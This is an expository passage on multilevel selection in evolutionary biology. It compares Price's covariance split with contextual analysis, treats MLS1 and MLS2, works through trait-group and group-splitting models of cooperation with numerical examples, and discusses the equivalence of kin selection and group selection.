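Under soft selection, the disagreement is reversed. Every group contributes the same number of offspring to the next generation, perhaps because each has the same limited resources, and members compete for shares of that fixed output. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, gives an example with five groups of ten organisms, of which 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 are small and the rest large. Each group produces 20 offspring. Large organisms take more than their share of the resources, so small ones produce only 0, 0, 5, 10 and 14 of the offspring in their groups. The small organisms' share of the population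 falls from 50% to 29%.

The groups have equal fitness, so Price's between-group term is zero. Contextual analysis, however, gives a group effect of +0.14 in favour of being small and an individual effect of −0.35 against it. The group effect is positive because every organism does better among small companions. A large organism leaves about 2.2 offspring in the group with nine large members out of ten, and 6 in the group where it is the only large one.

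| | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators in two groups | +0.030 | −0.013 | +0.038 | −0.021 | +0.017 |
| Fast zebras in two herds | +0.015 | +0.027 | 0 | +0.042 | +0.042 |
| Small organisms under soft selection | 0 | −0.21 | +0.14 | −0.35 | −0.21 |

### Which method tracks causes

Okasha (2004) favors contextual analysis. In the zebra case, a biologist could predict the whole outcome without knowing which zebra lived in which herd, so crediting the herds with any of it seems odd. Okasha adds that biologists became interested in group selection largely because it might explain altruism, and an altruist by definition affects the fitness of its companions. A measure that can show group selection where companions have no effect on one another is poorly suited to that purpose.

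Supporters of Price's split can avoid this result by defining groups more strictly. Sober and Wilson define a group as a set of individuals who affect one another's fitness through a given trait. By that definition, the zebras don't form groups with respect to speed, so there is no selection between groups to measure. This definition does not settle the disagreement over soft selection, however, because the ten members of a group in that case do affect one another's fitness.

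Okasha finds soft selection harder to judge. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that selection at any level requires differences in fitness at that level, and under soft selection groups do not differ in fitness. Okasha answers that Lewontin's principle certainly holds when a group's fitness is its number of daughter groups, but that the dispute is about whether it holds when a group's fitness is only the average fitness of its members. Biologists who study two correlated traits also routinely measure selection on one while holding the other constant, and contextual analysis does the same with an individual's trait and the group's average for that trait.

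Another objection comes from applying the methods one level down, to genes inside organisms. Suppose that an organism with two copies of gene A passes on 16 gene copies, one with two copies of gene B passes on 8, and one with a copy of each passes on 12 (8 of A and 4 of B). Each A then leaves 8 copies and each B leaves 4, whatever gene it is paired with. Contextual analysis therefore counts all the selection as selection between genes, even though the organisms differ in fitness. Okasha concedes that this is absurd but doubts that the comparison with groups is close enough to matter. A group has its fitness only because of the fitness of its members, whereas a gene is copied through the organism's reproduction.

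According to Bourrat's *Generalizing Contextual Analysis* (2016), Okasha later changed his mind about soft selection, and in a 2006 book he preferred Price's answer for that case while still favouring contextual analysis elsewhere. Bourrat thinks Price's split gets the intuitive answer there for the wrong reason, since it never separates group effects from by-products of individual selection. He also rejects contextual analysis for soft selection, because it violates the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. In Okasha's example, a large individual has 2 more offspring than a small one in the evenly mixed group and about 4.4 more in the group with nine small members, but contextual analysis uses a single *β*₁ for both groups. Bourrat recommends a hierarchical linear model, a type of regression common in the social sciences that can allow an individual's trait to have different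 effects in different groups.

Another awkward feature of contextual analysis, which Bourrat also describes, is that a group's average includes the individual whose fitness is being explained. The neighbour approach, as he and Okasha call it, uses the average of the other members instead. In the groups of a hundred, this changes the coefficient for a cooperator's own trait from −1 to −0.95, because the cooperator gets back 0.05 of its contribution. In groups of four with the same multiplier, the coefficient would be +0.25. Whether cooperating counts as lowering the cooperator's own fitness would then depend on the method. This is the old disagreement over weak altruism in another form. The neighbour approach doesn't settle the question of soft selection either. Okasha (2004), in *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance*, compares three ways of splitting the change and finds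 none wholly satisfactory.

Gardner raises a more basic objection, that contextual analysis does not measure group selection in any traditional sense because it explains the fitness of individuals and treats the group as part of their surroundings. In Price's between-group term, by contrast, the groups themselves have traits and fitnesses. Some field biologists accept contextual analysis as a measure of group selection. Philson, Martin and Blumstein (2025), in *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, use it on marmots and define group-level selection as the effect of a group's traits on individual fitness.

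Part of this dispute is about what to call group selection, and no calculation can settle that. Contextual analysis comes closer to settling the causal question, because it estimates what would happen to an individual of the same type in a different group. In 1984 Sober proposed much the same test, which is whether an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing would change if it moved to another group and kept its own trait. They would change for the large organism under soft selection but not for the fast zebra.

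Even so, a regression only estimates the answer from individuals that happen to live in different groups. If Group A also had better soil than Group B, the estimated effect of Group A's cooperators would include the effect of the soil. Researchers who can move individuals between groups, or assemble groups themselves, have much better evidence. Martins and Nomura similarly conclude that neither method's algebra is enough to identify causes, and that each method is only as good as its fit to the process that produced the data. This matters because about half of the 94 studies they reviewed used a split of this kind mainly to explain causes.

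### Counting members and counting groups

In both Price's split and contextual analysis, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. Both methods therefore measure only MLS1, which tracks types of individual, such as the cooperators in the two groups of a hundred.

MLS2 instead tracks types of group and counts daughter groups. In selection between species, for example, species with a certain trait become more common if they split into new species more often than others, however many organisms each contains.

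The two measures can rank the same groups differently. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, takes an example from Okasha's book in which two groups each produce twelve daughter individuals. Group A's daughters form four groups of three, while Group B's form three groups of four. The parent groups are equally fit by MLS1, but Group A is fitter by MLS2.

Kramer and Meunier regard MLS1 and MLS2 as different natural processes and think both help explain how new kinds of organism arose. When single cells first lived in clusters, a cluster's success was the number of cells it produced. Once clusters reproduced as units, their success could be measured by counting offspring clusters, and the descendants of some of these clusters are now multicellular organisms. On this view, a major transition in evolution is a shift from MLS1 to MLS2.

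Gardner argues that biologists can do without the distinction. He measures a group's success by its reproductive value, which is its expected long-term genetic contribution to future generations. Suppose that life is better in a group of four, where each member has a reproductive value of 1.25, than in a group of three, where each member has a value of 1. Group A's twelve daughters are then worth 12 and Group B's twelve are worth 15. Adding up daughter groups gives the same totals, because A has four groups worth 3 each and B has three worth 5 each. Group B is therefore ahead, even though it has no more daughters than Group A and fewer daughter groups. Simply counting individuals or groups works only if those being counted are of similar quality.

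Reproductive value is a better measure than either count where biologists can estimate it, but using it has consequences that not everyone will accept. Many biologists describe cancer as selection among the cells of a body. Most tumours die with their host and leave nothing to later generations, so their cells have no reproductive value, and Gardner concludes that their spread is not selection in the strict sense. (He makes an exception for cancers that pass from animal to animal, like the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils.)

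Gardner also finds that groups cannot always serve as units of selection. If a wasp lays one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, the brother and sister compete inside it and clearly form a group. But males and females reproduce in different ways, so he calculates selection separately for each sex, and the results may not combine meaningfully into one fitness for the pair. Insect colonies with several castes, which are among the most popular examples of group selection, have the same problem.

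Bourrat accepts Gardner's solution only for some cases, because he thinks MLS1 and MLS2 can differ in more than the number of individuals or groups produced. He uses the distinction to defend his hierarchical model against the objection from genes inside organisms, arguing that the problem cases belong to MLS2, while the methods being compared apply only to MLS1. In other work, which Martins and Nomura cite, he questions whether MLS1 and MLS2 are always distinct evolutionary processes.

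Martins and Nomura use the distinction between MLS1 and MLS2 to describe what a model tracks, without assuming that it marks two separate processes in nature. In one part of their review, 56 studies mainly concerned the level at which selection acts. Of these, 25 used MLS1, 25 used MLS2 and 6 mixed the two.

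## Models with temporary groups and with groups that split

In the two groups of a hundred, cooperators became more common only because most of them started out in the same group. A theory of group selection has to explain how such an uneven distribution arises and what restores it after free-riders have spread or the groups have mixed. Modellers have concentrated on populations whose groups last for part of a life cycle and then dissolve into a common pool, and on populations whose groups persist, grow and split.

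### Trait groups

D. S. Wilson published a model of temporary groups in 1975 and reprinted the paper in his doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Group Selection* (Wilson, 1976). In the thesis, he starts from the fact that most organisms do nearly all their travelling in one short stage of life. A caterpillar lives on one plant or a few, but the butterfly it becomes crosses whole fields. Caterpillars therefore feed, compete and escape predators in much smaller populations than the one in which butterflies mate. Wilson called these smaller populations trait groups. Some have clear edges, like the mosquito larvae in one small container of water. Each plant or territorial animal, however, is the centre of its own trait group, which consists of its immediate neighbours.

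The model repeats three steps.

1. Grouping: individuals from the common pool settle into trait groups of *N* members.
2. Interaction: each carrier of a trait changes its own fitness by *d* and the fitness of every other member of its group by *e*. For a warning call, *d* is negative and *e* is positive.
3. Dispersal: everyone leaves, the survivors reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and the offspring form the next pool.

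The mice in the haystack model bred for several generations before they dispersed, whereas a trait group lasts less than one generation.

Inside a single group, carriers out-reproduce the others only if *d* is larger than *e*, because a non-carrier receives *e* from every carrier and a carrier receives it from one fewer. Across the whole population, the result also depends on how unevenly the carriers are spread. Let *G* be the share of carriers in the average carrier's group minus the share in the average non-carrier's group. (In the two groups of a hundred, this gap was 0.36.) Wilson's condition for the trait to spread then becomes

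*d* + (*NG* − 1)*e* > 0

If all groups have the same share of carriers, *G* is 0 and the trait spreads only if *d* exceeds *e*, as in a single group. If carriers and non-carriers never share a group, *G* is 1 and the trait spreads whenever it raises the total fitness of the group. Wilson concluded that the traditional ideas of individual and group selection are the ends of a continuum, and that real populations lie between them.

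When groups form at random, carriers and non-carriers have the same companions on average. But each carrier also counts as a member of its own group, so *G* is 1/*N*, and random grouping is not at the individual end. The second term of the condition disappears, leaving *d* > 0. Any trait that raises its carrier's own number of offspring will therefore spread, even if it raises the companions' numbers by more. The trait can spread without any group consisting entirely of carriers, which Maynard Smith's haystack model required.

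### Weak and strong altruism

Random grouping therefore favours weak altruism but cannot favour strong altruism, in which *d* is negative. Santos and Szathmáry (2008), in *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism*, credit Hamilton with the formal proof for groups that form at random and last one generation.

Calling the spread of weak altruism "group selection" is partly a matter of taste. Wilson conceded that his process "never really violates the concept of individual selection", since the type with the most offspring per head always spreads. He thought the controversy had focused too much on altruism, and that the real question was whether populations come to maximise their collective fitness, by selfish means or otherwise. However, the model can explain sacrifice only if carriers meet each other more often than they would by chance.

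In a public-goods game with five players and a multiplier of 3, a contribution of 1 becomes 3 and each player receives 0.6. The contributor loses 0.4, so contributing is strong altruism. The assortment among partners, *F*, is the chance that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator minus the chance that a free-rider's partner is one. The table shows the average payoffs when half of the population cooperates.

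| Assortment *F* | Cooperators among a cooperator's four partners | Cooperators among a free-rider's four partners | Cooperator's payoff | Free-rider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1/6 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.16 | 0.84 |

The break-even point follows from tracing where the benefits go. One fifth of the multiplied contribution returns to the cooperator. The other four fifths go to its partners, and a cooperator also receives from its own partners, of whom 4*F* more are cooperators than a free-rider's would be. Cooperation spreads if

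3(1/5 + 4*F*/5) > 1

which requires *F* to exceed 1/6. The threshold is the same whatever share of the population cooperates, because every contribution adds the same amount.

Santos and Szathmáry give Hamilton's general form of the condition. If an altruist gives up *k* units of fitness and adds *K* units to the joint fitness of its companions, then *K*/*k* must exceed 1/*F*. In the five-player game *k* is 0.4 and *K* is 2.4, so the ratio is 6.

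An assortment of 1/6 can arise without any ability to recognise other cooperators. Wilson describes insects whose females arrive at random and lay their eggs in the same trait group. If each female lays ten eggs, and her offspring inherit her type, every altruistic larva has nine altruistic siblings in its group. The larvae mix freely and don't favour their siblings, but altruism spreads as long as each altruist loses less than nine times what it gives to each companion. (Wilson did not count this as traditional kin selection, although the siblings are what makes it work.)

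Incomplete dispersal also produces assortment. In *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012) treat the trait-group model as one extreme of a model in which only some individuals change groups. Each new group descends from an old one, chosen with probability proportional to the average fitness of its members. A fraction of individuals then migrates at random. Unless everyone migrates, as in the trait-group model, members of a group tend to share recent ancestors and therefore types.

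For weak selection and rare altruists, their formula gives a relatedness above the five-player game's threshold of 1/6 as long as fewer than about 29% of individuals migrate per generation. This limit falls quickly as groups grow. In groups of 50, an altruistic trait with the same ratio of benefit to cost is favored only if less than 5% migrate.

Schonmann and colleagues attribute this pessimism about large groups to the habit of studying games played only once. In their alternative, altruists contribute in the first round and continue only if enough of the group contributed in the previous one. An altruist among free-riders then loses one contribution and stops, while a group with enough altruists collects the benefit in every round. Suppose each contribution gives others a total benefit three times what the altruist gives up. In large groups under weak selection, altruism needs a relatedness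 of 33% if the game has one round, but by their equation only about 11% if it has 100 rounds and 7% if it has 1,000. Shared hunting or food-sharing can plausibly recur that often in a long life. The behaviour is still strong altruism by their definition, because any single altruist would have more offspring if it switched to free-riding.

Santos and Szathmáry tested whether strong altruism could spread without assortment. They simulated 240 individuals in random groups of four, and placed a gene for strong altruism on a chromosome with other genes that made groups more productive when their members differed. Without those other genes, the altruism gene disappeared in all of more than 250,000 attempts. With 64 of them and little recombination, it was sometimes inherited along with a successful combination and took over the population, in about 6 of every 10,000 introductions. This shows that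 strong altruism can spread in random groups, but the effect is weak. The gene started at a frequency of about 5%, and a gene with no effect on fitness would take over from there about one time in twenty.

### A model of groups that split

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak introduced the best-known model of splitting groups in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006). The population consists of *m* groups, each with at most *n* members. A cooperator gives a partner a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself, and a free-rider bears no cost.

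1. Interaction: everyone plays against all the other members of its group. The average payoff, multiplied by a small number *w*, is added to a baseline fitness that is the same for all.
2. Birth: one individual in the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness. The offspring has its parent's type and joins its parent's group.
3. Growth: if the group still has no more than *n* members, the next birth follows.
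4. Death or splitting: if the group has outgrown *n*, then with probability 1 − *q* a random member dies. With probability *q* the group splits instead, and each member goes at random to one of two daughter groups.
5. Removal: after a split, a random group dies, which keeps the number of groups at *m*.

Groups of cooperators split more often only because their members reproduce faster and the groups therefore outgrow the limit more often, not because any rule rewards a group for being cooperative.

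Traulsen and Nowak asked when a single cooperator in a population of free-riders has a better chance of taking over than a mutant with no effect on fitness, whose chance is 1/(*nm*). The answer is simple if selection is weak (*w* is close to zero, so terms in *w*² can be ignored) and groups split so rarely that one type has almost always taken over a group before it splits. The cooperator then succeeds in two stages, and multiplying their probabilities gives a rough derivation of the threshold.

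The cooperator's descendants first have to take over their own group. Inside it, a cooperator's payoff is lower than a free-rider's by *c* + *b*/(*n* − 1), since it pays the cost and cannot receive its own benefit. For weak selection, a constant disadvantage of this size reduces the chance of a takeover from 1/*n* to

(1/*n*)[1 − (*w*/2)(*c*(*n* − 1) + *b*)]

The group of cooperators then has to take over the population of groups. Its members each earn *b* − *c*, while the members of the other groups earn nothing. By the same rule, its chance is

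(1/*m*)[1 + (*w*/2)(*b* − *c*)(*m* − 1)]

The product exceeds 1/(*nm*) if (*b* − *c*)(*m* − 1) is larger than *c*(*n* − 1) + *b*, which rearranges to *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/(*m* − 2). When there are many groups, this is close to Traulsen and Nowak's published condition:

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

With 40 groups of at most 20, the benefit has to be more than 1.5 times the cost. Doubling the group size to 40 raises the threshold to 2, because a cooperator has to overcome its disadvantage against more group-mates. Adding groups lowers the threshold, because the cooperative group's advantage then applies through a longer series of replacements. (Kin-selection theorists later derived the same threshold from relatedness.)

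Migration makes cooperation harder. Suppose each newborn moves to a random group with probability *λ*. A lone free-rider that arrives among cooperators is more likely to take over the group than a lone cooperator that arrives among free-riders. When migration is rare and groups are large, this lowers the advantage of cooperative groups from *b* − *c* to about *b* − *c* − *zc*, where *z* is *λ* divided by the splitting probability *q*. The threshold becomes 1 + *z* + *n*/*m*. If *λ* equals *q*, *z* is 1, and the threshold in the example rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

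The model explains how strong altruism can spread without any initial assortment. Chance fills some small groups with cooperators, and splitting multiplies those groups before free-riders reach them. Cooperators count as favoured if a single one takes over the population more often than a mutant with no effect on fitness would. In a population of 800, such a mutant takes over once in 800 attempts, and under weak selection a favoured cooperator succeeds only slightly more often. The formula stops applying if groups split so often that many still contain both cooperators and free-riders when they split.

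### How splitting creates differences between groups

Later modellers gave groups births and deaths of their own. In Burton Simon's 2010 framework, individuals are born and die in continuous time while groups split and go extinct, with separate rates for each kind of event. The rates can depend on a group's size or composition, so a modeller can let cooperation directly affect the survival of groups. Shishi Luo's 2014 model also has two levels and continuous time, but its groups have a fixed size and reproduce by replacing other groups with exact copies of themselves, whereas a group that splits in Simon's framework can produce daughter groups that differ from it.

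Simon, Yaroslav Ispolatov and Michael Doebeli examined those differences in *Fission as a source of variation for group selection* (2024). *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) describes and reuses that method. A number *r* sets how unevenly each type divides between the two daughter groups. When *r* is 1, the division is as uneven as if each member were assigned to a daughter group by coin toss. The variance between the daughters is proportional to *r*², unless the division is so uneven that one daughter gets all of a type.

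When a group of 100 with 50 cooperators splits by coin toss, the share of cooperators in each daughter typically differs from 50% by about 5 percentage points, in opposite directions. With *r* at 2, the typical deviation is 10 points. In a group of ten, coin tosses produce a deviation of about 16 points without any increase in *r*. Splitting therefore creates new differences between groups for selection to act on, even while selection within groups makes every group less cooperative. These differences are largest when groups are small or when similar individuals leave together.

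In the most extreme kind of splitting, a group releases single individuals, each of which founds a new group. Every new group then starts out uniform, as in a haystack with one founder. Henriques, van Vliet and Doebeli (2021), in *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities*, compared this with many other ways of dividing a group of cells. In their simulations, mutation kept turning cooperators into cheaters, and they compared how high the mutation rate could go under each way of dividing before cheaters drove the population extinct. For groups of one species, populations with single-cell founders withstood the highest rate.

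A group founded by a single cell can fail if it needs several species that feed one another. A single cooperating cell brings no cheaters, but it also lacks its partners. Henriques and colleagues found that, without migration, such communities did better with larger founding groups, even though these included cheaters. With migration, single-cell founders were best again. Migration raised the threshold for cooperation in Traulsen and Nowak's model, but in these communities it also brings in the missing species, so its effect depends on what a group needs to function.

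### Competition between neighbouring groups

In the models of Traulsen and Nowak, Simon and Luo, every group competes equally with every other. Akdeniz and van Veelen ask in *The cancellation effect at the group level* what happens if groups compete mainly with their neighbours. If offspring groups settle nearby, a cooperative group tends to have cooperative neighbours. When it reproduces, its offspring often replace another cooperative group, so cooperation gains little. Biologists already knew this problem, called the cancellation effect, from models of individuals in space.

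To isolate the effect, Akdeniz and van Veelen place groups of *n* individuals around a ring. Free-riders reproduce faster within each group, groups with more cooperators copy themselves more often, and neighbouring groups sometimes exchange members. In the local version, a new group replaces one of its parent's neighbours. In the global version, a random group anywhere on the ring dies, and the groups in between shift by one place so that the new group can settle beside its parent. New groups therefore stay near their parents in both versions, which differ only in whether groups compete locally or globally.

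For weak selection and many groups, the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs is proportional to

(1 − *R*)/(1 + (*n* − 1)*R*) with global competition, and

(1 − *R*)/(1 + (*n* − 1)*R* − *nR*₁) with local competition,

where *R* is the relatedness between members of the same group and *R*₁ is the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. Take groups of ten with an *R* of 0.5 and an *R*₁ of 0.3. The lower part of the fraction drops from 5.5 to 2.5, so cooperation needs 2.2 times as much benefit for the same cost. In the full model *R* is somewhat higher under local competition, which makes up for part of this. But Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the local threshold is always higher once there are more than three groups.

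The gap is largest at intermediate migration rates. It vanishes if migration is so rare that nearly every group is uniform, or so frequent that it mixes the whole population between births. This matters for fieldwork because researchers often use genetic differences between groups to estimate how large a benefit cooperation must provide to evolve. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that the usual calculation assumes global competition, so it makes conditions look too favourable to cooperation if real groups compete mostly with their neighbours.

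Ispolatov and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that cooperation survives only with local selection. Their 1,000 groups are also arranged on a ring, but cooperation puts both individuals and groups at a disadvantage. Individuals play a prisoner's dilemma inside their group, and each group plays one against its two neighbours, using its members' average cooperation as its strategy. A group therefore does best if its neighbours cooperate and it does not. When any group can compete with any other, cooperation disappears. On the ring, the result depends on which group replaces which.

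| Group that splits | Group it replaces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One with a high payoff compared with the whole ring | A random neighbour | Cooperation disappears, even without selection inside groups |
| One with a high payoff compared with the whole ring | The neighbour with the lower payoff | Cooperation can persist |
| The better-performing neighbour of a group that has died | The dead group | Cooperation can persist, even if the dead group was chosen at random |

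The two papers agree once "local" is defined precisely. In both, the cancellation effect applies when a group replaces a random neighbour. Cooperation does better in Ispolatov and colleagues' other two cases because selection depends on how neighbours compare with each other, so a group at the edge of a cooperative region can expand into a less cooperative one. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's model, cooperation can spread despite cancellation because a cooperative group starts with an advantage.

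In the 2026 model, cooperation can persist without everyone cooperating fully. On a two-dimensional grid, with a benefit 4.5 times the cost, the average level of cooperation settled at 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at 0.51 when selection inside groups was twice as strong.

### Many types and fast-growing cheaters

Most of these models contain only cooperators and free-riders, but the microbes in an animal's gut belong to many types, and one type may help a second while harming a third. In *Multilevel selection in multitype populations*, de Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen (2026) put 1,000 types into a version of the Traulsen–Nowak model, with random payoffs for every pair and a low, steady rate of immigration. They sort pairs by whether, with no other types present, one type would always win, the two would coexist, or whichever started out more common would win.

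Dividing a population of at most 120 into groups made coexisting pairs of types rarer, while pairs in which the more common type wins became more frequent. The types that prospered were those that do well among their own kind, as cooperators do, although many of them would not count as cooperators in every pairing. Different types could then fill different groups, which made the population more diverse than an undivided one of the same size if groups split rarely. When groups split every time they outgrew their limit, however, the successful types spread so fast that diversity fell below that of the undivided population. A benefit to cooperation in a two-type model is therefore weak evidence of how splitting affects a whole community.

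A model with a constant number of groups also cannot show the whole population dying out. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which the number of groups can change. At each step there is a fixed probability that one group dies, regardless of how many groups there are, so each group is less likely to die when there are more groups. Cheaters reproduce up to four times as fast as cooperators, but groups with more cooperators are less likely to be the one that dies.

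Suppose a group splits when it reaches ten members and the chance of a death at each step is 0.7. By the paper's approximation, a population of only cooperators needs about 44 groups to grow, whereas a population of only the fastest cheaters needs about 11. A population that starts with 20 groups of cooperators will probably die out. If half of the 20 groups are cheaters, the cheaters multiply and can carry the total past 44. Groups of cooperators, which are more likely to survive, then replace the cheaters. In this sense cheaters behave as altruists at the level of groups, since their growth saves the population in which they are replaced.

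Cheaters rescue cooperation in this model, but the population eventually consists of only cooperators or only cheaters, or it dies out. If the environment has room for more than 11 groups but fewer than 44, cooperators can displace the cheaters and then die out themselves. The rescue depends on cooperation giving groups only a relative advantage. When Babajanyan and colleagues let cooperation lower the overall number of group deaths, cooperators no longer needed cheaters.

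A fixed number of deaths per step is artificial, so they also simulated a bacterial film in which only the cells at the surface are exposed to predators. Some cells produce a sticky material that holds neighbours together, but making it slows their division. A single founding cell established a film in 72 of 100 trials if it did not produce the material, but in only 19 of 100 if it did. Once a film of non-producers was established, a single mutant that produced the material took it over in 99 of 100 trials.

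## Whether group selection and kin selection are the same process

Maynard Smith's 1964 paper contrasted kin selection with group selection, and for years biologists treated the two as rival explanations of altruism. In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) report that most researchers in the field now regard them as equivalent, although a minority still disagrees.

The central result of kin selection theory is Hamilton's rule. Natural selection favours a social behaviour if

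*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the fitness cost to the actor, *b* is the benefit to the recipients, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, which is why the biologist J. B. S. Haldane is said to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Hamilton first measured *r* by shared ancestry. Biologists now usually count any genetic similarity between actor and recipient, whatever its source. In a game with cooperators and free-riders, *r* is then the same quantity as *F*, the assortment among partners in the five-player game.

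### Two ways to split the same change

In the two groups of a hundred, a cooperator gives up 1 and gets 0.05 back, so *c* is 0.95. Its 99 companions receive 4.95 between them, which is *b*. Cooperators make up 67.7% of an average cooperator's companions and 32.3% of an average free-rider's, so *r* is 0.354. *rb* is therefore 1.75, which exceeds *c* by 0.8, and this equals the difference between the 12.4 offspring of an average cooperator and the 11.6 of an average free-rider. With the milder split of 70 and 30 cooperators, *r* drops to 0.152 and *rb* to 0.75, which is less than *c*, so cooperation declines.

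Price's split of the same population gave +0.030 for selection between groups and −0.013 for selection within them. The two methods agree because when groups differ in their share of cooperators, members of the same group also resemble one another. In the example, 36% of the variance in cooperation lies between groups, and the average cooperator's group has a share of cooperators 36 percentage points higher than the average free-rider's group (*r* is slightly lower only because it excludes the actor). Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes the correlation within groups and the relative variation among them as two ways of expressing the same partition of variance.

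Birch and Okasha derive the equivalence from the Price equation. Both methods divide up the covariance between fitness and trait. The multilevel method is Price's split, while the kin selection method uses a regression of fitness on an individual's own trait and the average trait of its companions, which is the neighbour approach to contextual analysis. If the two coefficients are called −*c* and *b*, the covariance becomes

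(*rb* − *c*)Var(*z*)

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.25, and dividing by the average fitness of 12 gives +0.017, as before. The two totals always match because they are the same covariance. The kin selection method is more general in one respect, because it does not require every individual to belong to exactly one group. For example, it can handle plants that each compete with their own nearest neighbours.

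### Relatedness in the Traulsen–Nowak model

Traulsen and Nowak doubted that kin selection could explain their model of splitting groups, and wrote that it would be interesting to see their threshold derived from kin selection. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) derived it in *Group selection and kin selection: Two concepts but one process*. They kept all of the model's assumptions and followed a new cooperator through the same two stages, first taking over its own group and then the whole population.

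Selection within the group depends only on how helping affects the helper's own fitness. Helping lowers that fitness, so selection opposes it at this stage.

Relatedness matters once groups compete with each other. Splits and migration are so rare in the model that each group is uniform by then. All its members descend from a single ancestor, and *r* equals 1. A migrant does not change this, because its descendants either die out or take over the group before the next split or migration.

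When *r* is 1, Hamilton's rule for the contest between groups requires only that *b* exceed *c*. The overall threshold is higher because the cooperator must first take over a group of free-riders. Lehmann and colleagues combined these two stages and recovered Traulsen and Nowak's exact result for weak selection, including the effect of migration.

A relatedness of 1 is extreme, so Lehmann and colleagues also built a model closer to those that kin selection theorists normally use. All adults breed at once and die, every group splits in every generation, and relatedness depends on the number of groups and the migration rate. For *m* groups of *n* members, helping spreads if

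*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* + *M*

where *M* is an effective number of migrants. It equals *λ*/*q* in Traulsen and Nowak's model, and 2*nλ* in the new one. With 40 groups of 20 and a migration rate of 2.5%, *M* is 1 in the new model and the threshold is 2.5, the same as in the original model when *λ* equals *q*. The threshold therefore doesn't depend on groups becoming uniform.

This derivation also explains why helping does so well in both models. When animals stay near their birthplace, their neighbours are relatives, which favours helping, but these relatives also compete for the same places. If a helper enables its neighbour to raise three more young and the area has no room for them, they displace other neighbours' young, which are just as closely related to the helper. This competition can cancel the benefit completely when all adults die after breeding, but it cancels only part of the benefit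 when some adults survive.

When groups compete across the whole population, a helper's relatives mostly displace unrelated agents rather than each other. This is because a group that grows quickly produces a daughter group, which can replace a group anywhere in the population. If daughter groups replaced neighbouring groups instead, relatives would again compete with each other to some extent, as they did in the ring model with local replacement.

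Lehmann and colleagues conclude that Traulsen and Nowak's mechanism is clearly kin selection, because individuals interact with others who share more recent ancestors with them than random members of the population do. This answers the claim that kin selection theory cannot handle the model, but it doesn't show that selection between groups is absent. Their derivation includes a stage in which groups compete.

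### The attack on inclusive fitness

In eusocial species, such as ants and termites, some colony members give up much or all of their own reproduction to raise the offspring of others. Kin selection theorists explain this through inclusive fitness, which adds up an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on everyone else's, weighting each effect on others by relatedness. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) rejected this whole approach in *The evolution of eusociality*.

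Nowak and colleagues argued that this sum is valid only under narrow conditions. Selection must be weak, interactions must take place in pairs and have effects that simply add up, and the population must have a certain kind of structure. They saw no need for inclusive fitness even then, because ordinary models of natural selection give the same answer. They also wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". In many models, cooperation spreads if some quantity exceeds *c*/*b*, but that quantity is usually not relatedness.

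Their other objections concerned real animals. In ants, bees and wasps, sisters share more genes (*r* is 3/4) than a mother shares with her daughters (1/2), and biologists once thought this explained why so many eusocial species are ants, bees or wasps. Later they found eusocial beetles, shrimps and mole rats without this genetic system, and the statistical association between the system and eusociality disappeared. Nowak and colleagues consider high relatedness a consequence of eusociality, because colonies grow by keeping their offspring, and they attribute eusociality itself to the advantage of a nest that the animals can defend.

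In 2011, 137 researchers signed a reply that accused Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson of "a misunderstanding of evolutionary theory and a misrepresentation of the empirical literature". Birch and Okasha, who quote the reply, add that the basic prediction of kin selection, that animals direct costly help mainly towards relatives, has held up well in microbes, insects and vertebrates. The haplodiploidy hypothesis, which attributed the evolution of sterile workers to the unusually close relatedness of sisters in ants, bees and wasps, was one application of kin selection theory. Its failure does not count against the theory's equivalence with group selection.

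Birch and Okasha think Nowak and colleagues were right about one version of Hamilton's rule and their critics were right about another. In the special version, which Nowak and colleagues were talking about, *b* and *c* are fixed payoffs, and the rule is exact only if payoffs are additive. In the general version, *b* and *c* are regression coefficients, and the rule is always true. Most kin selection theorists use an approximate version, which assumes weak selection but works for many non-additive payoffs.

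### When relatedness is not enough

In *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*, van Veelen (2009) proves that Hamilton's rule gives the right direction of selection in any public-goods game where the effects of contributions are additive. When they are not additive and groups have more than two members, relatedness can be the wrong thing to measure.

A small example shows why. In a population divided into groups of three, half the agents cooperate. Each cooperator loses 1. If all three members of a group cooperate, each receives 4. The table compares two ways of distributing the same number of cooperators among the groups.

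| | Some groups have three cooperators | No group has three cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 25% with three cooperators, 75% with one | 75% with two cooperators, 25% with none |
| Cooperators among a cooperator's partners | 50% | 50% |
| Cooperators among a free-rider's partners | 50% | 50% |
| Cooperator's average payoff | +1 | −1 |
| Free-rider's average payoff | 0 | 0 |

Relatedness is zero in both populations, but cooperation spreads in one and declines in the other, so no fixed values of *b* and *c* can make Hamilton's rule correct for both. Price's division of selection into within-group and between-group parts does distinguish the two populations. Selection within groups opposes cooperation equally in both, but selection between groups strongly favours it in the population with some full groups and slightly opposes it in the other.

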